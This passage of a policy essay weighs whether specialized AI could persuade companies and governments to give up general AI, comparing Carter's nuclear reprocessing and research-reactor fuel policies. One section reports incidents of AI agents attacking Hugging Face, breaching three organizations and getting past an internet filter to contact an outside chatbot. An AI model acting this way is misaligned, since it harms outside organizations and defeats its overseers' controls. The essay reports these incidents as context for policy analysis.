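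The announced terms do not specifically address how the two countries test their most advanced systems or keep people in control of them, though "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include both. The governments have one earlier agreement on human control to build on. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement restricts only one use of AI and does not limit how general either country can make its systems.

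In their announced positions, neither government offers to give up general AI or suggests that specialized systems would be enough. Even the Tsinghua collection, written to encourage cooperation, has a chapter comparing the Chinese and American paths to AGI. An alert channel would make that competition less dangerous if both sides used it honestly, but it would not require either to stop. It would be most useful if both kept building powerful systems.

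## Why AI companies want general systems

The companies that supply the Genesis Mission with general models have their own reasons for building them. They might accept specialized systems instead if they want generality for the money it earns or for what it makes possible, and specialized systems could do the same, but not if they want generality for its own sake.

### What the companies say they want

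In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI loved its current products but was "here for the glorious future," and that it was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

The largest Chinese developers have similar goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the business news site 36Kr in 2023 and 2024 that his company was working toward AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual conference that AGI was a certainty but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that improves itself.

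Meta puts more emphasis on personal use. In a letter dated July 30, 2025, reprinted in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg promised to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone". Jackson pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’* (2025) that the letter also advertised Meta's smart glasses. A year later, Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* described a single agent that would help its owner with health, money, work, relationships and hobbies.

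Statements like these are partly advertising. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that the claim that AGI is near is central to how AI companies attract investment. But Meta has spent far more on AGI than advertising it would require. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put that company's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of its superintelligence laboratory, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). Zuckerberg asked Wang whether a check for "$100 billion or $200 billion" was sure to pay off, and Meta went ahead although Wang could not guarantee it, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg reveals uncertainty behind Meta’s $200 billion AI push*.

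### One model for many markets

One general model can earn money in many markets, which is the simplest reason to take such a risk. Meta released Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, and suggests using it for tasks from understanding a lease to interpreting health information. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reports that Meta will sell the best versions to businesses and build the model into Muse, its consumer assistant, which orders groceries and books travel. A company with many kinds of customer can spread the cost of training over all of them.

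The leading companies already earn large sums by selling a small number of general models to a very wide range of customers. In late September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures are for revenue and don't show whether either company makes a profit.

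Portfolio's *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026) puts Meta's planned investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 at up to $145 billion. If Meta wants to recover that in five years and keeps half of its sales revenue after running costs, it needs $58 billion a year in additional sales. The next year's investment will raise that target. A company that sold only protein predictions would be very unlikely to reach it.

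Advertising shows that specialized AI can make a lot of money. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Google earned about $238 billion from ads in 2023, with the help of algorithms that decide which ads people see. Meta also earns most of its revenue from advertising. The two companies' ad systems may be the most profitable specialized AI anyone has built. Both companies use the profits to pay for general AI, because a company that already dominates one market looks for growth in others.

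Companies can also earn more by connecting services than by selling them separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of Microsoft 365, whose parts become more useful to a customer who uses all of them. An assistant that can read a user's email, check the calendar and book a flight has the same advantage over three programs that each do one of these.

A demonstration could still influence a company that wants generality for the money, if it showed that specialized AI was profitable. Investors would be interested in a group of specialized products that earned more per dollar invested than a general model. They have already shown some impatience with Meta, which reported its lowest free cash flow in years before Muse Wonder came out, and whose shares fell 8%. AlphaFold doesn't demonstrate profit, because DeepMind gave most of its value away.

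### AI that speeds up AI research

General models also help their makers build the next model. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the second estimate.

Fortune (2026) reports that, according to figures OpenAI published on September 6, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. It also reports that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solved most of them. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

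All of these figures are self-reported, by companies that benefit from appearing to be ahead. They also measure activity, and a laboratory can run more experiments without learning more. Even if the figures are accurate, the part of the work that people still do limits the gain. If AI does a share *a* of the research in no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

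1 / (1 − a).

With *a* at 26%, the factor is about 1.35. It reaches 10 only when AI does 90% of the work. Anthropic's figure counts work that people supervise, so the real effect in August was probably smaller than 1.35. The rapid rise in *a* since February matters more to the company, because each further increase has a larger effect than the one before.

A system that could do AI research would need to read papers, write software, design experiments and interpret results, which would already make it fairly general, even though AI research is a single field. If it still counts as specialized, opponents of general AI should fear it more than any other specialized system, because it could build a general one.

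A specialized system's success in biology gives a company little reason to give up the faster research it hopes to get from general AI. Some specialized systems would even make general AI more attractive. One that designed better chips, for example, would make general models cheaper to train. The argument for a decisive lead also depends on the hope of faster research, so a company that believes its competitors are automating their research will be reluctant to stop developing general AI.

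### Tasks nobody planned for

To build a specialized system, developers have to identify a task, collect data for it and train a model. A general model can attempt tasks its developers never considered. For example, Zuckerberg's essay describes his agent planning recipes for him to bake with his daughter each weekend and ordering the ingredients. No company would train a specialized model for that family, but a general assistant can serve millions of people with equally specific requests.

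Developers also hope for abilities that they can't yet name. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, its logarithm is

L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that a customer cares about. In a passage quoted by Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki gives as the reason to care that progress on it should "lead to emergence of entirely new capabilities".

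The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's measurements on its own unpublished code. The table's last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | L | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
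| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

On these numbers, a modest improvement in predicting the next piece of code came with the ability to do original mathematics. Better prediction doesn't fully explain this ability, since Pachocki acknowledges that training models to reason in steps makes them far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Outsiders also can't check the measurements, which were made on private data. But OpenAI evidently believes that further general training will produce abilities it hasn't planned, and it invests accordingly.

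Companies hope that a general system will handle tasks nobody planned for. Specialized demonstrations do little to answer this, because each one covers a task that someone did plan for. Even after a hundred of them, a company would still wonder about the next unexpected task. A quick, cheap way to make new specialized systems as needs arose would address this hope better, although asking a general model may soon be the quickest way to make them.

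A company that hopes its next model will have useful abilities nobody planned also risks getting dangerous ones, because it can't predict what the model will be able to do. Evidence of dangerous surprises could therefore weaken this reason for building general systems more than evidence that specialized systems are useful could.

### Mission, talent and prestige

Some people at these companies want to build a general intelligence whether or not it is profitable. This is the only reason that involves valuing generality for its own sake. Liang is the clearest case. Before DeepSeek, he ran a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares, and the profits from this specialized AI business gave him the money to pursue AGI. In 2023 he told 36Kr that it would be hard to find a commercial reason for his new company's research, and he cited curiosity instead.

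OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), tells a related story in his September essay *An Alien Mind*. One night in mid-2023, he and a colleague first saw results that convinced them they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They stayed at the office thinking about the prospect of machines smarter than people, rather than about uses for them, such as products or scientific results. He describes the thought as sobering.

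Prestige and talent are less direct reasons to build general systems. Liang said in 2024 that publishing DeepSeek's models openly brought respect and helped attract people. Meta has offered star researchers salaries in the millions as it tries to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These researchers can choose their employer, and many want to work on the most capable models. A company that announced it would build only weather models might lose them to a competitor.

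A demonstration of what specialized AI can do could change what researchers admire. AlphaFold won its developers a Nobel Prize, and a few more such prizes might make specialized work the better career. Researchers may also start to see general AI as work to avoid. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

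A founder's mission is harder to change. Someone who wants to create a mind won't accept a better protein predictor as a substitute. It is uncertain how many executives feel this way, because they currently also have commercial reasons to build general systems. It would become clear if general models lost money for years while specialized ones did well, because the companies that kept building general models would be the ones that value generality for its own sake.

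### The case for specialized products

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that companies and their customers overrate generality. They base this largely on how engineers keep complicated software reliable, which is by dividing it into modules that each do one clearly defined job. Engineers can then test, repair or replace one module without touching the others. SHA-256, for example, is a short program that turns any file into a fixed-length fingerprint. Because it does only that, experts have been able to examine it for decades, and nearly all complex modern software now relies on it.

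Giving a module a narrow job also lets developers restrict its access. A model that reads X-rays needs the image and enough computing power, but no access to the internet, the camera or the hospital's files. If someone hacks it, the damage stays small. A general assistant that handles a person's correspondence and shopping needs far more access.

Training adds another weakness. To become good at everything, a model has to learn from text collected across the web, where private or malicious material is hard to find and remove. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite research showing that models with more parameters are more vulnerable to poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

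The paper extends the argument to economics. Adam Smith found that workers in a pin factory produced more when each specialized in one of eighteen steps. Software doesn't get bored or ill from such work, so the usual objection to specialization doesn't apply. As a warning, the paper cites the company town, where one firm was employer, landlord, shopkeeper and school authority, and did many of these jobs badly.

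El-Mhamdi and colleagues also give a statistical argument for the other side, called Stein's paradox. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate k unrelated quantities and has one measurement of each, x₁ to x_k, all with a random error of variance 1. The obvious method is to use each measurement as it stands. But if k is at least 3, the statistician can expect a smaller total squared error from multiplying every measurement by

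1 − (k − 2) / (x₁² + … + x_k²).

If the squares of five measurements add up to 12, each measurement is multiplied by a factor of 1 − 3/12 = 0.75, so a measurement of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.5. The estimates improve as a group because each one uses information from the others, even when the quantities are unrelated. This is a simple precedent for training one model on everything.

The paper replies that the theorem leaves out the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Another limitation is that the theorem guarantees a lower error only for the whole group, so any single estimate may get worse. That guarantee is more useful to a company selling to every industry than to a hospital that only needs its X-rays read correctly.

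El-Mhamdi and colleagues show why a customer might prefer a specialized product, which it can audit and confine, but they don't show that the seller should stop building general models. They judge specialization only by the services a system offers outsiders, so a company could train a very general model and still satisfy these customers by selling it to hospitals as an X-ray reader and to banks as a fraud detector. Demand for specialized products would make AI safer to use, but a campaigner against general AI also needs to change what companies train.

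### Executives who dislike the term AGI

Several executives seem to care little about AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that milestones like AGI are "kind of senseless at this point", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. He would rather ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens". Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Amodei prefers to write about "powerful AI", and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella has suggested that the real benchmark would be 10% growth in the world economy.

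None of these remarks led to narrower systems. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train general models, and the tokens Huang wants to see are mostly the output of such models. In late October 2025, more than two months after Altman rejected AGI as a useful term, OpenAI said its goal was to build an automated AI researcher. Amodei's "powerful AI" would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. World growth of 10% would probably require AI that is more general than most definitions of AGI require.

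Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, is the closest to an exception. In November 2025 he announced a team to work on what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning systems that solve particular problems within set limits. Medical diagnosis was among the team's first subjects. This goal resembles what the campaigners want, but Microsoft has kept selling general assistants.

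An executive who drops the term AGI gives up a vague label and keeps the product.

### What slowed companies down in 2026

Companies did hold back in 2026, after their own agents had broken into other organizations' systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Both companies announced pauses:

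| Company | Incident | What it paused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Breaches of three organizations | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks |
| OpenAI | Agent that got past an internet filter | The affected run, then other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models |

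These pauses were sacrifices in a market where a few weeks can matter. They came after evidence of danger, which in the decision model raises R, the loss a company expects from general AI. Neither company cited the strength of specialized systems as a reason to stop. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later. In September it tied the end of its pause to better safeguards, not to a change in what it was building.

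The executives who have since called for slower progress still have the same goal. On September 12, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordination on the pace of development, and Altman agreed to the evaluators. When Anthropic went public on November 19, Amodei repeated that the company would adjust the pace of its training and releases to how well people could control its models.

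Pachocki went further in the September essay, according to the summary in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary, but could not make the world safe alone and wanted governments to help enforce common safety standards. He also acknowledged that researchers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it toward AI that improves itself. They could therefore choose a different direction. But in the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defenses against other AI, though he calls racing ahead at all costs absurd.

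In his November post, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay below them until they can monitor their models better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. As of the first reports, no other developer had agreed to the proposal.

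Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a cap on it would restrict language models but not AlphaFold or the weather models. While the cap lasted, companies would have more reason to invest in specialized systems, which would help the campaigners. Pachocki doesn't present this as a purpose of the proposal, though, and he expects developers to go beyond each limit once they reach the agreed safety milestone.

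Meta has resisted coordination. Zuckerberg argued in October that companies behave responsibly out of self-interest and that each laboratory should handle safety as part of its normal work. But Meta, the company least sympathetic to a general slowdown, had delayed Muse for months over safety concerns. The other companies made similar concessions for similar reasons.

### Alexandr Wang's warning

On November 22, a few hours after Pachocki's post, Wang published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that the proof had passed several computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians thought it almost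 certainly valid.

Wang saw the proof as a sign that intelligence no longer limits AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He expects general models to acquire the know-how and become the greatest source of progress in nearly every field, though the need for it could also support an argument for specialized systems, since a good archive such as the Protein Data Bank supplies know-how about one field. He also considers AI research much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so he expects models to automate it, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

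Wang then warned that people could hardly control AI that improved itself without limits. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and only ask how to make it safe, and he urged the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'". Campaigners for tool AI could agree with nearly all of this, but Wang didn't specify the actions or say whether Meta was on the default path. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and called for a specific measure, a ban on superintelligence.

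Wang came closest to a concrete proposal the next day, when he noted that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself. This would limit the use of general models in AI research, which many people consider their most dangerous use. But it would not make AI more specialized, because customers would mostly be using general models too.

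The limit would also weaken as companies built more data centers. Suppose a laboratory uses 50 of its 100 units of computing power for self-improvement, then cuts that share to 10%, or 10 units. If its total computing power doubles every year, 10% will amount to 80 units after three years, more than before the cut. A cap on the amount of computing power would last longer, but Wang didn't ask for one. Six weeks earlier, when Meta released Muse Wonder, Zuckerberg had said the company was already working on the next model and that development would probably go "quite a bit faster from here".

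## Two American attempts to persuade by example in nuclear energy

As far as the public record shows, no government has asked another to give up general AI because specialized systems are good enough. Jimmy Carter's administration made a similar argument about nuclear energy twice within about a year. In April 1977, Carter indefinitely postponed the commercial extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel in the United States, partly to show other countries that they could do without it too. In 1978, his Energy Department began developing a safer fuel to replace the bomb-grade uranium in research reactors. The main nuclear countries refused to give up plutonium, but dozens of research reactors switched to the safer fuel.

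### Why civilian fuel can also make bombs

Ordinary reactors get most of their energy by splitting atoms of uranium-235, which make up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Rossin writes in *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that power reactors in the 1970s used uranium enriched to 3% or 4%, while weapons used 93%.

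Governments treat 20% enrichment as the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, because a bomb made from uranium below that level would be impractically large. Many research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes rather than generating electricity, ran on uranium enriched to about 90%. Anyone who took enough of their fresh fuel could make a bomb without an enrichment plant.

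Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which makes up 1% to 2% of the spent fuel. Intense radiation makes that fuel very hard to steal or handle. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then go into new fuel or a weapon. Engineers wanted plutonium mainly for breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they burn and would get far more energy from each ton of uranium. People called a future energy supply based on plutonium fuel a "plutonium economy".

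Rossin, a former president of the American Nuclear Society who opposed Carter's policy, points out that plutonium from power reactors is poor material for weapons. It contains isotopes that constantly release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. He thinks an advanced country that wanted bombs would find a better way to make them. But he reports that the United States set off a device made of such plutonium in 1962, and he concedes that terrorists or a desperate government might settle for an unreliable weapon.

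Inspectors can monitor a reprocessing plant, but small measurement errors matter. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate up to 8 tons of plutonium a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. If the plant's measurements were off by 1%, inspectors could lose track of 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs. A country could also expel the inspectors and make bombs from its plutonium before anyone could respond.

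### Carter's example

The change in policy began under Carter's predecessor, Gerald Ford, who said in October 1976 that the United States should no longer regard reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. On April 7, 1977, Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money for a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina (Carter 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). He also delayed the commercial use of breeder reactors.

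Carter proposed that other countries use low-enriched uranium once and store the spent fuel instead of reprocessing it. He promised to expand American enrichment capacity and asked Congress to let the government guarantee deliveries abroad. Citing American experience, he said that "a viable and economic nuclear power program can be sustained without such reprocessing".

His officials saw the decision partly as a message to other countries. The State Department had advised that the domestic program, more than anything else, would "convey a signal", according to papers in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). Officials didn't expect the signal to be enough. An administration summary of the nonproliferation bill, kept by the American Presidency Project, says there is "no such thing as an effective unilateral non-proliferation policy". Congress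 passed the bill in 1978 as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required the government to seek a right of consent over the reprocessing of any fuel the United States had supplied, including in Western Europe.

Carter acknowledged in his statement that many countries saw nuclear power as their only real opportunity to depend less on foreign oil, whereas the United States had plenty of coal. Resources' *Limiting Nuclear Proliferation* reports that energy-poor countries felt only the United States was in a position to put the danger of proliferation ahead of energy supply. The example was less impressive because the United States was giving up less than those countries would have to.

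### What the Fuel Cycle Evaluation concluded

Carter's proposed study became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which began in October 1977 and grew to include 66 countries. Their experts met 134 times in eight working groups to examine uranium supplies, enrichment, fuel supply guarantees, reprocessing, breeders, spent fuel, waste and alternative reactors. Skjoldebrand explains in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* that the participants had agreed from the start to conduct a technical study, not a negotiation. Its results were not binding, and the final reports of February 1980 made no policy recommendations.

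The Evaluation supported much of what Carter had said about economics. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980) lists its findings for the American nuclear regulator. The Evaluation found that countries could store spent fuel safely for long periods, that disposal without reprocessing looked realistic, and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. But it also found that some countries valued recycling for energy independence, and that breeders could bring considerable benefits if their costs fell far enough.

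The experts also looked for a technical way to make reprocessing safe. One idea was co-processing, which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium so that nobody can use the product directly in a bomb. Another was to make the plutonium dangerously radioactive. The Evaluation concluded that such measures would do a lot to prevent theft but much less to stop a government that owned the plant, and that inspections and international institutions were more important.

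Both sides could claim support from these findings. Hanrahan wrote his summary partly because people were saying that the United States had endorsed the passages favorable to reprocessing. In the House of Commons, a member asked whether the Evaluation had vindicated Britain's stand on reprocessing (Hansard, 1980).

By mid-1979, Carter's government had won much of the argument about the cost of recycling plutonium, but it had not changed what its rivals did at home. Carter's own negotiator, Gerard Smith, described the situation to him in a secret note, *Memorandum From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith*. Smith wrote that other countries now fairly widely accepted that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors had little economic advantage. Japan, France, Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union also largely agreed on the need to stop reprocessing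 plants from spreading widely. Yet "none of these countries is prepared to imitate the U.S. by foreswearing reprocessing".

### Why the allies kept reprocessing

Japan imported nearly all its oil, and the Arab embargo of 1973 had frightened its leaders. Japan had also just spent $200 million on a reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura, which needed American permission to use fuel of American origin. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Costello, 2003) reports that Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the matter one of "life or death". Japanese officials complained that their country had built its nuclear program with American guidance and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

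The Japanese adviser Ryukichi Imai conceded most of Carter's economic case. In talks with American officials, he acknowledged that plutonium was not economical as a fuel at the time and that its commercial use was neither possible nor necessary in the near term. He still wanted Japan to continue the research. Japan valued reprocessing because it might eventually reduce the country's need for foreign uranium, and the low price of uranium at the time did not change that.

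Some arithmetic shows how little the cost savings mattered. Rossin puts fuel at a quarter of the cost of generating nuclear power, and generation at less than half of what customers paid for electricity. If recycling made fuel 10% cheaper, bills would fall by less than

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25%.

Carter's advisers could take this as proof that giving up reprocessing cost almost nothing, but a government worried about the next embargo would conclude that the Americans were measuring cost when they should have been measuring security of supply.

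In 1977, Carter let Tokai Mura open for two years, with a limit on how much fuel it could process. In return, Japan agreed to experiment with co-processing and to take no major steps toward a larger plant during the Evaluation. It also delayed a facility for converting plutonium into solid form, for which it had already paid $5 million. These were real concessions, but Japan made them while negotiating over fuel that Washington controlled, so they don't show that the American example had persuaded it.

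In Western Europe, a different set of interests led to the same result. An American memo of November 1979, published by the National Security Archive as *Observations on Our Differences with the West Europeans over Non-Proliferation*, describes them:

- France considered the breeder the reactor of the future and wanted to be its leading supplier.
- France and Britain had contracts to reprocess foreign fuel, especially from Japan, at prices that helped pay for their new plants.
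- West German regulators and much of the public believed that reprocessing was essential to dealing with nuclear waste. The government also resented any rule that treated West Germany worse than countries with nuclear weapons.

The memo also describes bitter opposition to the 1978 Act, especially its threat to cut off nuclear trade with countries that refused American terms. The Europeans expected Washington to soften the law within a few years, so they had less reason to compromise.

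They guessed correctly. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1981, and his administration later gave Japan general consent to reprocess American fuel. Restraint that may not survive the next election is a weak example, because a rival can wait for it to end.

Carter had some success in limiting the spread of reprocessing technology, as France and West Germany held back from new exports of reprocessing plants. He was only partly responsible, because this restraint began with talks among supplier countries before he took office. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the states that mattered most accepted a norm against spreading the technology but not one against using it themselves. South Korea, whose agreements with the United States prevent it from reprocessing, has since asked why it can't reprocess as Japan does.

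### How the economics turned out

The forecasts behind the plutonium economy were far too high. The Evaluation's participants expected the non-communist world to have between 850 and 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The entire world had about 350. With so many fewer reactors, uranium stayed cheap, and the main economic reason for breeders disappeared.

Japan's Monju breeder ran for only 250 days in more than twenty years, and in 2016 the government decided to close it. By then Japan owned about 48 tons of separated plutonium with no clear use, most of it stored in Europe. In August 2024, the company building the Rokkasho reprocessing plant postponed its completion for the 27th time. West Germany abandoned its own large plant in 1989. Britain closed its main commercial plant in 2018, and in 2025 its government decided to dispose of its civilian plutonium instead of using it as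 fuel.

France is the main exception. It shut its large breeder, Superphénix, in the late 1990s but still reprocesses spent fuel and recycles the plutonium in ordinary reactors. Russia operates breeders, and India and China have continued to develop them. A government may want the technology for energy security even though it costs more than using uranium once.

Keeny argues in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that this history demonstrated the wisdom of Carter's decision. He had chaired the panel whose report influenced that decision, so he was judging his own advice. Rossin replies that American policy itself did much of the damage, because years of uncertainty drove away investors and made the United States lose its technological lead. That may partly explain why Barnwell never opened, even after Reagan lifted the ban. But it can't explain the trouble with Superphénix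 and Monju, which the French and Japanese governments had backed despite American policy.

Carter's economic argument was therefore mostly right, but the best evidence for it arrived after other countries had signed contracts and built plants. In 1977 he could only point to reactors that were running well without reprocessing and to forecasts that they would continue to, and his rivals had forecasts of their own. Some in Japan came to share his view. A Japanese government research institute concluded in a 1980 report that the country didn't need a second reprocessing plant. An American official called the report a "bombshell", but Japan went ahead with Rokkasho.

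### A safer fuel for research reactors

Carter's government addressed bomb-grade uranium and plutonium under the same presidential directive. In 1978 the Energy Department started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It aimed to let reactors switch to uranium enriched to less than 20% without losing much performance. The program began two years before the Evaluation reached its conclusions, so the Evaluation can only have supported it, although Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, traced the program to those conclusions in an article from around 2000. The Evaluation's final reports did describe lower enrichment for research reactors as one possible way to reduce the danger of misuse.

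The difficulty was one of space. A research reactor needs a lot of uranium-235 in a small core to produce an intense beam of neutrons. The amount in each cubic centimeter of fuel is

uranium-235 = density of uranium × enrichment.

Going from 93% to 20% enrichment leaves only about a fifth as much uranium-235, unless engineers can pack in nearly five times as much uranium. Argonne and its partners therefore developed denser fuels. The densities and years below come from *Nuclear Engineering International*, and multiplying each density by the enrichment gives the last column:

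| Fuel | Ready by | Uranium, grams per cm³ | Enrichment | Uranium-235, grams per cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densest fuel on sale when the program began | about 1980 | 1.4 | 93% | 1.30 |
| The same fuel, less enriched | about 1980 | 1.4 | 20% | 0.28 |
| Uranium aluminide | 1983 | 2.2 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Uranium oxide | 1984 | 3.1 | 20% | 0.62 |
| Uranium silicide | 1986 | 4.8 | 20% | 0.96 |
| Uranium-molybdenum | in development in 2000 | up to 9 | 20% | up to 1.80 |

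Many reactors used bomb-grade fuel with much less uranium than the 1.4 grams in the first row. Fuel with 1 gram of uranium per cubic centimeter, enriched to 93%, contained 0.93 grams of uranium-235. Silicide fuel could match that amount, but its extra uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons. *Nuclear Engineering International* gives a typical loss of about 15% of the neutron flux, the number of neutrons passing through a given area each second. It estimates that up to 95% of research reactors could convert if they accepted such a loss.

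The 15% loss was noticeable to operators. The magazine describes FRG-1, a German reactor that converted in 1991 and cost about $14 million a year to run. If it delivered 15% less for the same money, it was in effect spending $2.1 million a year on nonproliferation, while competing reactors that kept the old fuel had no such loss. The article is unsigned and clearly takes the side of operators who had converted, but its complaint is reasonable, because even a good substitute is easier to accept when competitors have to accept it too.

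### Who converted and who held out

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that only 39 of the 105 reactors on the program's list had converted by July 2004. Conversions sped up afterwards, when fear of nuclear terrorism brought more money. Argonne National Laboratory later counted more than 70 research reactors converted and nearly 30 others verified as shut down. The closures removed bomb-grade fuel from use, but they are not evidence that the substitute fuel persuaded anyone, since many research reactors close because they are old or short of money.

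American control of fuel helped persuade reactor operators to switch to low-enriched uranium. The United States had supplied much of the bomb-grade uranium used in research reactors outside the communist countries. In 1992, Congress limited exports of this uranium to operators who could not yet use low-enriched fuel and who agreed to switch once a suitable one existed. Washington also offered to take back spent fuel of American origin. Few other places would accept it, so cooperating could solve an expensive problem for an operator whose storage pool was full.

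China's part in the program is especially relevant to persuading a rival. It had built several very small research reactors, called Miniature Neutron Source Reactors, at home and abroad. Each held about a kilogram of uranium enriched to around 90%. Working with Argonne and the IAEA, Chinese engineers converted their own prototype near Beijing in 2016. They then helped convert Ghana's reactor in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018, and China took back the bomb-grade fuel. The new cores in Ghana and Nigeria run at about 34 kilowatts instead of roughly 30 to keep the neutron flux at its old level.

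The conversions required little of China, because the reactors could still do the same work and Chinese companies made the replacement fuel. By the end of 2018, however, the reactors of the same type in Pakistan, Iran and Syria still used bomb-grade uranium, even though a good substitute existed and China, the original supplier, was helping other owners to convert.

The best-known holdout was a German reactor, FRM-II, near Munich. Its designers wanted a very intense neutron source and chose a compact core with uranium enriched to 93%. According to *Nuclear Engineering International*, they accepted a performance loss of no more than about 5%, while many other operators accepted 15%. They relied on a passage in the Evaluation that said some high-performance reactors still needed highly enriched fuel. But according to the magazine, the passage reflected the weaker fuels of 1980, and a redesigned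 core with low-enriched uranium could have given users the same neutron flux.

American pressure failed because Russia agreed to supply FRM-II with uranium. The reactor started up in 2004. Its operating license, issued in 2003, required a conversion to less enriched fuel by the end of 2010, but the operator repeatedly delayed the conversion. In 2023, the operator and the German authorities agreed on a plan to convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel. The plan became possible only after two more decades of work on denser fuels.

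The United States also set an imperfect example. It converted many of its university reactors, but several of its most powerful research reactors kept using bomb-grade fuel while engineers worked on a replacement fuel. Foreign operators could see that Washington made an exception for the reactors it valued most.

### Why the safer fuel did better

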